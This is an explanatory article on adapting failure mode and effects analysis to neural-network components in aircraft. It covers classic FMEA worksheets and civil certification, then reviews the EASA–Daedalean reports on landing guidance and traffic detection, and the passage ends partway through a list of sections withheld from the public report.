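# Failure mode and effects analysis for machine-learning components in aircraft

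## How failure mode analysis works in aviation, and why neural networks do not fit it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, before a machine enters service, how each part could fail and what would follow. Engineers go through the parts one at a time and write the results in a table. If they also rate how critical each failure is, based on its severity and probability, the method is called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). The method developed in American military contracting, where the Department of Defense required an FMECA from its aerospace contractors, and civil aviation and nuclear power later adopted it, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*.

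Engineers devised FMEA for parts that break. Several companies have since built neural networks for aircraft functions such as finding a runway in a camera image, and a neural network can give a wrong answer even when every part of the aircraft is working properly. To understand how this affects FMEA, readers need to know what goes into its table and how certification authorities use it.

### Filling in the worksheet

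The classic description is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A. The analyst begins by choosing an item and a level of detail. An aircraft divides into systems, systems into units and units into parts, and the analysis can start at any of these levels. In the hardware approach, the analyst takes physical parts from the drawings and asks how each can fail, usually working upward. In the functional approach, the analyst lists the item's intended outputs and asks how each can go wrong. This suits complex systems and designs whose hardware is not yet settled. In both approaches, the contractor must first define failure in writing, using "performance parameters and allowable limits" for each output.

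The analyst next lists the item's functions and the failure modes of each function. A failure mode is the way an item fails, as seen at its output. Every analysis must cover at least the modes on a Department of Defense checklist: the item operates too early, fails to operate when it should, operates intermittently, fails to stop when it should, loses its output, or gives a degraded output. The analyst adds any other modes specific to the item, then records one or more probable causes for each mode. These may be physical or chemical processes, defects of design or manufacture, or misuse of the part.

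The analyst then traces the effects upward, from the item to the next higher level and to the whole aircraft. Further columns record how the crew would notice the failure and what would reduce its effects, such as a backup unit or a crew procedure. Finally, the analyst assigns a severity category based on the worst potential consequence. Category I (catastrophic) means possible death or loss of the aircraft. Category II (critical) means severe injury, or major damage that makes the mission fail. Category III (marginal) means minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission. Category IV means only unscheduled maintenance.

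This invented example shows one row of such a worksheet, with its columns listed from top to bottom. The item is a relay that switches on the electric heater of an airspeed probe.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Heater relay, left airspeed probe |
| Function | Connect the heater to its power supply on command |
| Failure mode | Does not close on command |
| Cause | Worn or corroded contacts |
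| Local effect | No current reaches the heater |
| Next higher effect | The probe ices up in icing conditions |
| End effect | The left airspeed display misleads the pilot |
| Detection | A current sensor lights a caution lamp |
| Compensating provision | A separate probe and display on the right |
| Severity | Category III |

The same relay would have further rows for contacts that fail to open and contacts that chatter. In each row, the analyst assumes that nothing else in the aircraft has failed, except when the failure would go unnoticed. If the relay had no current sensor, the analyst would also have to consider the effect of a second failure combined with the hidden one.

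The finished report lists all Category I and II failure modes and all single failure points, which are items whose failure brings down the system because no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for it. The contractor must explain why each entry remains in the design. The analysis helps only if it is finished in time to change the design. In the standard's foreword, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the most common criticism of FMECA has been its limited use in improving designs, because analysts did their work too late and in isolation from the designers.

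### The criticality number

To rank the rows by more than severity, the analyst can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β · α · λ · t

- λ is the part's failure rate, usually in failures per hour.
- α is the failure mode ratio, the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form. If the analyst has listed every mode, the α values of a part add up to one.
- β is the probability that the stated loss follows, given that the failure mode has occurred.
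- t is the operating time in the mission phase, in hours or operating cycles.

Suppose the relay fails once in 100,000 hours, so λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. Three in ten of these failures leave the heater cold (α = 0.3). The aircraft meets ice only occasionally, so the analyst estimates a one in ten chance that a cold heater leads to a misleading display (β = 0.1). For a two-hour flight, C = 0.1 × 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2 = 6 × 10⁻⁷, or six misleading displays in ten million flights. The relay's criticality in a severity category is the sum of the C values for all its failure modes in that category.

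These factors differ a good deal in quality. The failure rate typically comes from a handbook, and the analyst adjusts it for the conditions of use. In the Department of Defense's worked example, the handbook figure is 0.1 failures per million hours, and factors for application, environment and quality (1.5, 40 and 1.2) raise it to 7.2. The mode ratio comes from test data if there are any, and otherwise from judgement. β is always a judgement, and the standard gives only rough bands for it: 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, and up to 0.1 for a possible one. The Department of Defense therefore tells readers to use the numbers to rank failure modes and to disregard their absolute values. Where there are no failure rates, analysts place each mode in one of five probability bands and plot it against severity in a matrix. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani,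 Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a cruder measure that civilian industry often uses, the risk priority number, which is the product of three scores from 1 to 10.

The whole calculation depends on λ, the rate at which a component fails over time. A relay has such a rate, but a computer program has no obvious equivalent, and the scope of the 1980 standard contains the sentence "This standard does not apply to software."

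### Where the worksheet fits in civil certification

Civil certification works from the top down, starting with the functions of the whole aircraft. Two industry guides from SAE International describe the process. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers development as a whole, and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023) covers the safety assessment. The magazine Aerospace America calls them the "what to do" book and the "how to do it" book. Neither is law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts their methods, if applied correctly, as a way to show that a large aeroplane meets the agency's safety rule for systems. The FAA circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that rule.

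Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then identify the failure conditions that would result if each function stopped or went wrong. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. Each has a severity class, which sets a limit on the condition's average probability per flight hour, called the quantitative safety objective. The table gives the FAA's classes and limits for large aeroplanes, and the development assurance level that normally follows from each class.

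| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, crew too busy to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
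| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The strictest limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes combined. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept these values because service experience with them has been acceptable, but it insists that they apply only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". An aircraft must also meet a separate requirement that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

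Once the limits are set, engineers build a fault tree, which starts with one failure condition at the top and traces it down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of events that could cause it. Early in the design, they use the tree to divide the permitted probability among the components. Once the parts exist, their FMEA supplies the failure modes and rates for the events at the bottom, and the engineers recalculate the tree to verify that the aircraft as designed stays within the limit. In a simple example from the FAA, a hidden failure in one component is present for a thousandth of the time, and a second component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The two failures then occur together at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit for a catastrophic condition.

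The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A shared power supply or design mistake would make them dependent, so the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

FMEA in its original part-by-part form was already hard to apply to aircraft electronics before anyone proposed to fly a neural network. A modern microcircuit has too many elements to examine one by one, and the FAA acknowledges that an exhaustive analysis of them is not feasible. Analysts instead perform a functional FMEA of the circuit and compensate for the lost precision with conservative assumptions, for instance that every failure of the circuit produces the condition they fear. The bottom-up table also tends to contain only the dominant failure modes. It can miss, in the FAA's example, an intermittent short circuit placed so that it defeats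 the monitor meant to catch it. Analysts are more likely to find such a case by working down a fault tree.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

The table includes its last column because design mistakes can also cause aircraft to fail. The relay in the example suffers a random failure, meaning a physical breakdown that occurs at some rate over time. Nobody can predict which of a thousand relays will fail next, but the number that fail each year is steady enough to measure. A mistake in a program is a systematic error, a design fault that recurs whenever its trigger does. Replacing a failed relay fixes the problem, but installing a new copy of the program does not, because every copy has contained the fault from the start and responds to the trigger in the same way.

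Under the FAA's definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers can find errors in simple equipment by testing every state it can be in. Complex systems have too many states to test, and engineers cannot determine all of them. For these systems they use development assurance, which is planned work to show that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. They check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The accepted guide for software is DO-178, from the standards body RTCA. The development assurance level of a function or item sets how much of this work it needs, from the most rigorous at level A to none for safety purposes at level E.

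This process does not produce a probability. Ganesh Pai, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) that the software guidelines avoid failure probabilities on purpose. One practical reason is that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would take something like a billion hours without a failure, which is over 100,000 years on one test rig. So the computer that runs a flight-control program has a failure rate for its processor and memory, but the program has only a level. The more severe the consequences of a failure could be, the lower the permitted probability for the hardware and the stricter the level for the software. But the level describes how carefully people worked, and there is no agreed way to turn it into a rate for use in a fault tree.

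### What a trained neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. The first layer multiplies these numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple curve or threshold. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer outputs the answer, such as the positions of a runway's four corners in the image. A network for images may have millions of weights.

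No programmer chooses a neural network's weights. In supervised learning, the kind that aviation has mostly considered, developers collect many examples with the correct answers, run them through the network and measure how far its answers are off. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats many times. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other firms, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write that data determine how a trained network behaves, whereas instructions determine how a conventional program behaves. They cover only systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they consider a reasonable first step towards certification.

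Once the developers freeze the weights, the network is a fixed function, and the same input always gives the same output. People often describe neural networks as unpredictable, and Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. That is a fair description of training, where chance enters through the sampling of the data and often through the algorithm. When Pai calls a static model deterministic, he is referring to the trained network, which is what runs on the aircraft.

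A neural network is useful because it generalises, meaning it also gives good answers for inputs that were not among its training examples. Generalisation is never perfect. A model's generalisation error is its expected error on inputs drawn from its operating conditions, including inputs it was not trained on. Developers describe these conditions in an operational design domain, which states the range of situations the network is for and how often each occurs. Nobody can calculate the generalisation error exactly, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input, but statistical theory can put a bound on it that holds with a stated confidence.

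Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of network may be unable to reproduce the true relation between images and runways, whatever its weights. The training examples are only a sample of the images the network will process. And the training algorithm may stop at weights that are good but not the best available. Careful work reduces all three but does not eliminate them, so a network may still misread a few images even if its development process was faultless. Ordinary software differs because a bug is a departure from a correct program that somebody could have written.

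### Where the method breaks down

An analyst can fill in an FMEA worksheet for a runway-detection network as long as the item is the whole network. One level down, the analyst could list every layer and weight, but designers did not give individual weights functions that could be entered in the worksheet. A microcircuit has more elements than anyone can list, but its designers divided it into blocks with known purposes, so a functional FMEA can analyze those blocks. In a neural network, the ability to find runways is spread across the trained weights, so the analyst cannot continue the sequence of item, function and failure mode below the level of the whole network.

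At that boundary, the failure mode column looks manageable. The FAA notes that the software of a system for predicting windshear, a sudden change of wind, may be very complex while its possible failures are few: false alerts, misleading information, or loss of the ability to predict. A runway finder could have a similar list: reporting a runway where there is none, missing a runway, or putting one in the wrong place. The last of these is hard to define because the corners that a network reports will nearly always be slightly off. Whether an error of two pixels counts as a failure depends on how far away the runway is and what the aircraft does with the answer. The analyst has to set that limit to define the failure mode.

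The causes column is even harder to fill in usefully. "Imperfect generalisation" would be true in every row and so would not help the analyst. Conditions such as low sun, a wet surface or faded markings would be more useful entries, but there is no parts list to collect them from, so the analyst cannot be sure that the α values cover everything.

The failure rate, λ, is also hard to apply to a neural network, because its weights do not wear out. The chip that stores them can break and has a failure rate like any other chip, but that rate does not cover images the network misreads when the hardware works. These misreadings are systematic, in that there is a fixed set of possible images that the network gets wrong every time.

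The network's failures still look random because nobody controls the order in which images arrive. If we knew how often each kind of image appears in service, we could add up the frequencies of those the network gets wrong and call the total its probability of failure, which is essentially how Pai defines it. This is a real probability, but it depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a network fails on every runway under fresh snow and on no others. Identical copies would fail often in northern Norway and never in Singapore. A relay's failure rate also varies with its environment, and the military handbook has correction factors for this, but they are based on long experience of how heat and vibration age a component. No such table exists for neural networks, and a condition that nobody thought of can change the failure rate from almost zero to almost one.

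The criticality number multiplies a failure rate by operating hours, but a network's errors are counted per image. If a network misreads one image in 10,000 and the camera delivers ten images a second, the network will process 36,000 images an hour and make three or four errors on average. Downstream software could ignore isolated errors. But successive images from one approach are nearly alike, so if the network misses the runway in one image, it will probably miss it in the next, and the number of consecutive misses is what matters to the pilot.

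The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to install two, because two relays, for example, seldom fail on the same flight. This does not work with two copies of one network, since they make the same errors when given the same image, which is a single failure by the FAA's definition. Networks that different teams have trained on different data should fail together less often, but the teams would have to measure how much less often, because some images, such as a runway half hidden in fog, are hard for all of them.

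Detection is the last column that is hard to fill in for a neural network. When a relay fails to close, its wire carries no current, and a sensor can report that. When a network locates the corners of a runway incorrectly, its output has the same format as a correct answer. Testing the network on stored images before departure does not help, because a network that passes once will pass every time, even if it then misjudges the runway it meets in flight. The 1980 standard requires the analyst to consider a second failure in combination with any failure that nobody can notice. For a network without an independent check, this requirement applies to every row.

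Aviation has dealt with systematic software errors for decades without probabilities, by assigning software a development assurance level. The level expresses confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. Nobody can have that confidence in a network whose own developers expect it to be wrong on some fraction of its inputs, and once they have measured that fraction, it would be odd to leave it out of the safety assessment. Pai expects the authorities to require both a development assurance level and a share of the quantitative safety objective. The network would then be the first kind of software in an aircraft to have a failure probability.

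Anyone who adapts FMEA to a neural network therefore has to decide what counts as a failure mode, including how large an error must be or how long it must last to qualify. They need a basis other than wear for estimating its probability, and evidence that the images used for the estimate resemble those the aircraft will encounter. They also have to identify something outside the network that would detect a wrong output while the crew can still act on it.

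## The EASA and Daedalean reports on landing guidance and traffic detection

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, took up these problems in 2019. Its AI Task Force worked with Daedalean, a Zurich company that had set out in 2016 to build flight-control software for autonomous aircraft. They studied two camera systems, one that guides a pilot to a runway (July 2019 to March 2020) and one that finds other aircraft in the sky (July 2020 to May 2021). In two reports, they propose a process for developing a neural network, a statistical limit on its average error, and a way to include its failures in an aircraft's safety assessment.

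### The authors and the company

EASA published a 104-page extract of the landing report in March 2020. A 113-page extract of the traffic report followed in May 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The current edition of the traffic report is *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024). This version, 1.1, adds an appendix on graphics processors that the partners had at first kept confidential, according to EASA's web page of the same name (2024).

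Six people from EASA, the regulator, and seven from Daedalean, the supplier, wrote the report together. The traffic detector was a Daedalean product, and no outside party checked it for the report. The report also states that it does not commit EASA to any future approval. EASA nevertheless used findings from both projects in the draft guidance on machine learning it released in April 2021, according to *EASA publishes second joint report on Learning Assurance for Neural Networks* (EASA, 2021).

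Daedalean expected to apply for certification soon. In May 2021 its chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Aviation Today that the company had "at least enough to file a real application for a real system". It planned to bring products to market with the avionics makers Honeywell Aerospace and Avidyne. Tech.eu's *UAV Destinus acquires Daedalean in $225M deal to boost AI capabilities* (2025) reports that four years later Daedalean agreed to be bought by Destinus, a European drone manufacturer, for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) in cash and stock. Warwick writes in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* that Destinus started in 2021 with plans for hypersonic aircraft and then turned to uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers. Ukraine already uses Destinus's Ruta cruise missile.

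The sale closed by late December 2025. According to ASDNews (2025), Daedalean's civil work is to continue, but Destinus also wants its technology for navigation without satellite signals and for interceptor seekers. Both Tech.eu and Warwick called Daedalean's avionics "certifiable" at the time of the deal, which does not establish whether any authority had approved them.

### The W-shaped process

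Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to the finished code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the code, the design and the requirements. This drawing has no place for data and training, which determine what a neural network does. EASA and Daedalean therefore put a second V into the middle of the first, which gives a W with these steps:

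1. Engineers write the system's requirements and assign some of them to the machine-learning component.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the types of network to try, the measures of error and the training set-up.
4. They train candidate networks, compare them on the validation set and keep the best one.
5. They run that one network on the test set, to estimate how well it generalises and to find the cases in which it fails.
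6. They convert the network so that it runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network for speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Independent reviewers check that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. The engineers verify the system against its original requirements.

Step 5, the middle peak of the W, passes the failure cases to the safety assessment. For the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues want this step to give detailed probability distributions for missing a real aircraft and for reporting one that is not there. These failures correspond to the failure mode column of an FMEA, and their probability distributions to the failure rate column.

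The estimates are sound only if the test images had no influence on the choice of network. If a team tries fifty networks on the test set and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and the network will do worse in service. Cima and colleagues admit that the 2020 report described this badly. They explain that repeated training and comparison belong entirely to step 4 and that a team may evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control. Converting a network for a smaller computer often means storing its weights with fewer digits, which can change its answers, so in step 7 the team has to confirm that the error rate from step 5 still holds on the aircraft's hardware.

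The process helps less with the causes column. Cima and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part with the triangular outline of a cone. This resemblance is a much more useful entry than "imperfect generalisation", because the developers can add pictures of cones to the training data and test whether the mistake stops. They found the cause by investigating a particular error, and could not have found it from the error rate alone. Cima and colleagues recommend this kind of investigation both during development and after incidents, but they do not offer a procedure that would find every such cause.

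Daedalean later tried out the W-shaped process with the FAA on its landing system, as Future Transport-News reported.

### The landing system and its hazard assessment

The system in the 2020 report is for small general aviation aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. Software finds the runway in an image from a forward-facing camera, crops the image to it and passes the crop to a neural network, which locates the runway's corners. Other software uses the corners to compute where the aircraft is and how far it is from the correct approach path. The pilot sees the result on a display, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system.

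EASA describes this case again in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), adding material from the later FAA project. The paper divides the system into four functions: detecting a runway, providing guidance, monitoring the system and exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft. These break down into 22 smaller functions, such as capturing the image, filtering the position estimate and signalling when the pilot should abandon the landing. The neural network performs only two of the 22, detecting the runway's position in an image and computing the runway's geometry from the cropped image. Conventional hardware and software perform the other 20, so an analyst could fill in ordinary FMEA rows for them.

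The error measures that EASA takes from the 2020 report for the network's two functions match the failure modes a runway finder would have. Recall, the share of real runways that the network finds, falls when the network misses one. Precision, the share of reported runways that are real, falls when the network reports a runway where there is none. The Jaccard distance measures misplacement. It is one minus the ratio of the area the reported and correct boxes share to the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores zero. EASA suggests this distance for choosing between models, which leaves open how large an error counts as a failure.

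The safety chapter of the 2020 report contains a preliminary functional hazard assessment. EASA's account of the report cites this assessment but doesn't mention an FMEA. AIN (2020) described the safety material as an outline for setting failure tolerances and the datasets needed to support them. EASA considers failure conditions up to Hazardous when the system is advisory. It expects more severe ones if the guidance goes directly to an autopilot, because an error in locating a runway corner could then affect the controls without a pilot intervening.

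### What the learning guarantee covers

The figure that leaves step 5 of the process has a standard form:

average error in service < error measured in development + ε

The left side is the generalisation error over all images from the operating conditions. The first term on the right is the error the developers measured on their own images. The margin ε is needed because those images are only a sample, and it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. "Error" can mean any measure for which lower is better, such as the share of missed aircraft or the distance between the reported and true positions.

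A simple case gives an idea of the size of the margin. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the developers test a finished network on n independent images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the bound fails to hold. For 10,000 images and a 1% chance of failure, ε is about 1.5 percentage points. A network that got 0.5% of the test images wrong would thus have a guaranteed error rate below about 2%. There are tighter bounds for networks with few errors, but all of them need independent images. Ten thousand frames from one video of one approach are nearly copies of each other and count for far fewer.

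The guarantee also applies only to average performance. Suppose a traffic detector misses aircraft in 0.1% of ordinary images but in 50% of images where the other aircraft is close to a low sun. If such images make up 1% of the operating conditions, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.6%. The detector would meet a 1% limit on the miss rate, even though a pilot flying west in the late afternoon could face conditions in which it fails half the time.

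Cima and colleagues call this problem bias. They address it by calculating the average separately for different parts of the operating conditions, so that poor performance in one part is visible. This needs much more data. If only 100 of the 10,000 test images have a low sun, the margin for low sun is 15 percentage points instead of 1.5. Someone also has to think of low sun as a category before anyone can calculate its average. More images will not solve that problem, which an FMEA analyst also faces when listing causes without a parts list.

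### Isolated and persistent errors

Even if errors are rare in any one image, they add up over a flight, so the traffic detector includes conventional software that compares each image with the ones before it.

The network works on single images. It receives a 12-megapixel picture in tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and draws a box around each aircraft it finds, with a category such as helicopter or drone. The tracking software links boxes from successive images. A new box starts a tentative track, which the pilot does not see. If matching boxes follow, the software confirms the track and reports it. If the network then misses the aircraft for a few images, the software estimates the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. If the misses continue, the software deletes the track.

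In this arrangement, Cima and colleagues treat the network as an imperfect sensor. Engineers have long combined noisy readings from radars and other instruments, often with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction based on earlier ones. For such filters, the errors should average zero, their typical size should be known, and an error in one reading should not make an error in the next more likely.

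The learning guarantee does not establish any of this. It limits the average size of the errors, but a network that always placed its boxes slightly too low could satisfy it, and no filter would remove the offset. Cima and colleagues would first correct the training data. If that failed, they would identify the conditions that produce the offset and handle those conditions another way, then test statistically whether the remaining errors average zero.

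Errors that run on from one image to the next are harder to deal with. Cima and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- An isolated error comes from an odd spot in the network's behaviour, where changing a single pixel might be enough to give the right answer. The next image is slightly different, so the network is no more likely than usual to get it wrong.
- A persistent error comes from conditions that were rare in the training data or that make the task harder in general. The next image shows the same conditions, so the network will probably get that wrong too.

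The difference greatly affects how often the tracking software loses an aircraft. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 1% of images, and the software deletes a track after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in five consecutive images is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the error rate per image is still 1% but each miss raises the chance of missing the next image to 90%, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 150.

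An FMEA of this system therefore needs separate rows for isolated and persistent failures to detect an aircraft, because their causes, rates and effects differ. The tracking software compensates for isolated misses, but a persistent miss removes an aircraft from the pilot's display or keeps it from ever appearing there. Cima and colleagues do not set out such rows, but they call for methods to verify that significant persistent errors are absent, and again suggest calculating averages over parts of the operating conditions.

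### Inputs outside the operating conditions

Both the guarantee and the filtering assume that the images in service come from the same range of conditions, in the same proportions, as the images in development. An input that breaks this assumption is out of distribution, and the measured error rate may not hold for it. For example, an image of fresh snow would be out of distribution for a network developed without such images.

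The traffic detector is meant to work only under visual flight rules, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft pitched by no more than 30 degrees and banked by no more than 60. The simplest check compares such parameters with their permitted ranges. Cima and colleagues add measures of the image itself, such as brightness, contrast and the amount of texture. They recommend calculating these for each region as well as for the whole image, since glare in one corner can hide an aircraft while the average brightness stays normal. They also warn against trusting automatic correction, because software can brighten a dark image until it passes the check, but the result may still lack the detail of an image taken in good light.

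These checks work only for properties that somebody has listed. A more general detector would learn what normal images look like, which is difficult because each tile has 786,432 numbers. The usual approach is to compress the image into a few numbers and check those. If the compressed version looks abnormal, the image is abnormal, but an abnormal image can still look normal once compressed, because compression may discard the feature that made it unusual. One type of compressor, the autoencoder, is a network that learns to reduce an image to a short code and rebuild the image from it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data.

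An out-of-distribution detector is a statistical test, so it will reject some good images and accept some bad ones. Cima and colleagues ask for a careful estimate of how often it will miss out-of-distribution images. In an FMEA, that estimate would belong in the detection column. It is also the hardest figure in the report to obtain, because the developers would have to estimate how often the detector misses kinds of image they have not collected.

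The network's own confidence is an unreliable substitute. Along with each box, the traffic detector's network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each category. These numbers can be treated as probabilities only if the network is right about 70% of the time when it outputs 0.7. Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks mostly had this property, and in 2017 that newer ones lacked it. Developers can rescale the numbers afterwards to restore it, but the rescaled values are still meaningful only for images like those used in development. The network can therefore assign high confidence to a wrong answer when it processes a new kind of image.

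### The hazard table

The fullest safety analysis in the public traffic report is its table of failure conditions. Cima and colleagues consider two uses of the same detector. In the advisory case, the system shows nearby aircraft to a pilot who also looks out of the window. In the autonomous case, it feeds a flight computer that avoids other aircraft by itself. The table below gives their main classifications. A threat is another aircraft on a collision course. Where the report has a single entry for situations with and without a threat, the table below repeats it for both.

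| Failure | Threat present | Advisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| System lost, with a warning | No | Minor | Minor |
| System lost, with a warning | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| System lost, no warning | No | Major | Hazardous |
| System lost, no warning | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, detected | No | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, detected | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
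| Wrong output, undetected | No | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, undetected | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In the advisory case, a failure is Minor if the pilot is warned of it, because the pilot can then follow a procedure and watch the sky more carefully. Without a warning, the pilot may rely on an empty display. The failure is then Major if there is no traffic and Hazardous if another aircraft is approaching, since the crew may not notice it in time. The analysis assumes no help from air traffic control, which may not be monitoring the airspace.

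Failures are more severe in the autonomous case because nobody is watching for other aircraft. An unannounced loss of traffic detection is classed as Hazardous even when no traffic is nearby, because a single outside event could then lead to a catastrophe. If that event occurs, the condition is Catastrophic. A false detection is also classed as Catastrophic, because the flight computer might push the nose down close to the ground to avoid an aircraft that does not exist.

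Under this division by threat, a power failure that stops the detector usually falls in the milder row, because the sky is usually empty. A neural network, however, can miss an aircraft only when one is present, and if that aircraft is on a collision course, the error falls in the Hazardous or Catastrophic row. Cima and colleagues make the related point that a missed aircraft may be more critical than a false report. The network's miss rate on approaching aircraft therefore matters most, and an overall average could hide it.

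The advisory column also depends on Cima and colleagues' assumption that the crew "do not reduce their alertness" to other traffic despite having the system. They give no evidence for this, and EASA's concept paper notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance even for a much simpler aid, a program that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. If pilots come to trust the display and look outside less, an undetected miss in the advisory case becomes more like one in the autonomous case, which is Catastrophic. On the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes, a change to Catastrophic would make the permitted probability a hundred times smaller.

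Even an alert pilot may fail to see many of the aircraft that the network misses, for the same reasons. Cima and colleagues show one helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and others that hardly stand out from the background. Multiplying the network's miss rate by the pilot's would treat the misses as independent and underestimate the chance that both miss the same aircraft.

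### The dispute over runtime monitors

Some engineers would avoid most of these problems by not relying on the network. The standards body ASTM International sets out this approach in F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. A complex function controls the aircraft in normal conditions. If a monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. The developers need to certify only the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot, and an automatic system takes over if the aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

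Cima and colleagues discuss an experimental taxiing system of this type, in which a neural network finds the centreline for the aircraft to follow. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program's output differs greatly from the network's, or if an autoencoder classifies the images as out of distribution. The system's developers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

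Cima and colleagues accept that such a design can work, but they reject it as a general substitute for evidence about the network. One reason is that a safe recovery may not exist. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on an active runway is dangerous. Another reason is that the monitor may have to be as complex as the network. To reveal that the traffic detector has missed an aircraft, a monitor would have to find that aircraft, and a team that could build and certify such a monitor should use it as the detector. Switching between controllers can also create new hazards, and they cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of a comparable arrangement. Finally, even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures without making them rare.

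Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, its tracking software and its out-of-distribution detector should together have a high development assurance level, and that adding an F3269 monitor should not lower it. At the time, EASA did not recognise F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues would also monitor the network in flight, and they describe their out-of-distribution detector as a runtime safety monitor. Their disagreement with F3269 is only about whether a good enough monitor excuses developers from showing that the network itself is reliable.

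The best reply to them comes from their own hazard table. In the advisory case, an undetected wrong output with a threat present is Hazardous, and a detected one is Minor. On the scale for large aeroplanes, a Minor condition may occur 10,000 times as often as a Hazardous one. Detecting a failure therefore helps greatly when a pilot can take over, even if the network fails just as often. A monitor can also be simpler than the network. The taxiing monitor needs only the aircraft's position to check that it is near the centreline, and satellite navigation supplies that without any image. EASA notes that landing guidance outputs can similarly be compared with satellite positions and the instrument landing system where these are available. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also advocates protecting a network from outside, presenting safety nets as a "safety-by-design" solution for certifying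 neural networks.

This reply is convincing for taxiing and, with the right equipment, for landing, but much weaker for traffic detection. Existing collision avoidance systems find other aircraft by the signals they transmit, and the camera's main purpose is to find aircraft that transmit nothing. A monitor would have no independent source of information about these aircraft unless the designers added another sensor, such as radar. The benefit is also limited in autonomous operation, where a detected failure with a threat present is still Hazardous in the hazard table. Designers would have to judge, for each function, what else on board could show that the network was wrong.

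EASA saw no need to add a layer of protection to the landing system in its advisory role. The system does switch off its own outputs when it detects an out-of-distribution image or estimates that its uncertainty is high.

### What the public version leaves out

The hazard table sets the severity of each failure condition, and the learning guarantee limits the network's average error. To connect them, an engineer has to work out how often errors in single images lead to each failure condition. Daedalean and EASA did at least some of this work, but they removed it from the public traffic report for confidentiality. They withheld five parts:

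- **The functional allocation**, which assigns the system's functions to its components. Without it, an outside reader cannot tell which failure conditions the network could cause by itself.
- **The tracking analysis**, which starts from known failure rates for the network and works out what the tracking software makes of them. A reader cannot check whether it allows for persistent errors or treats every image as independent.
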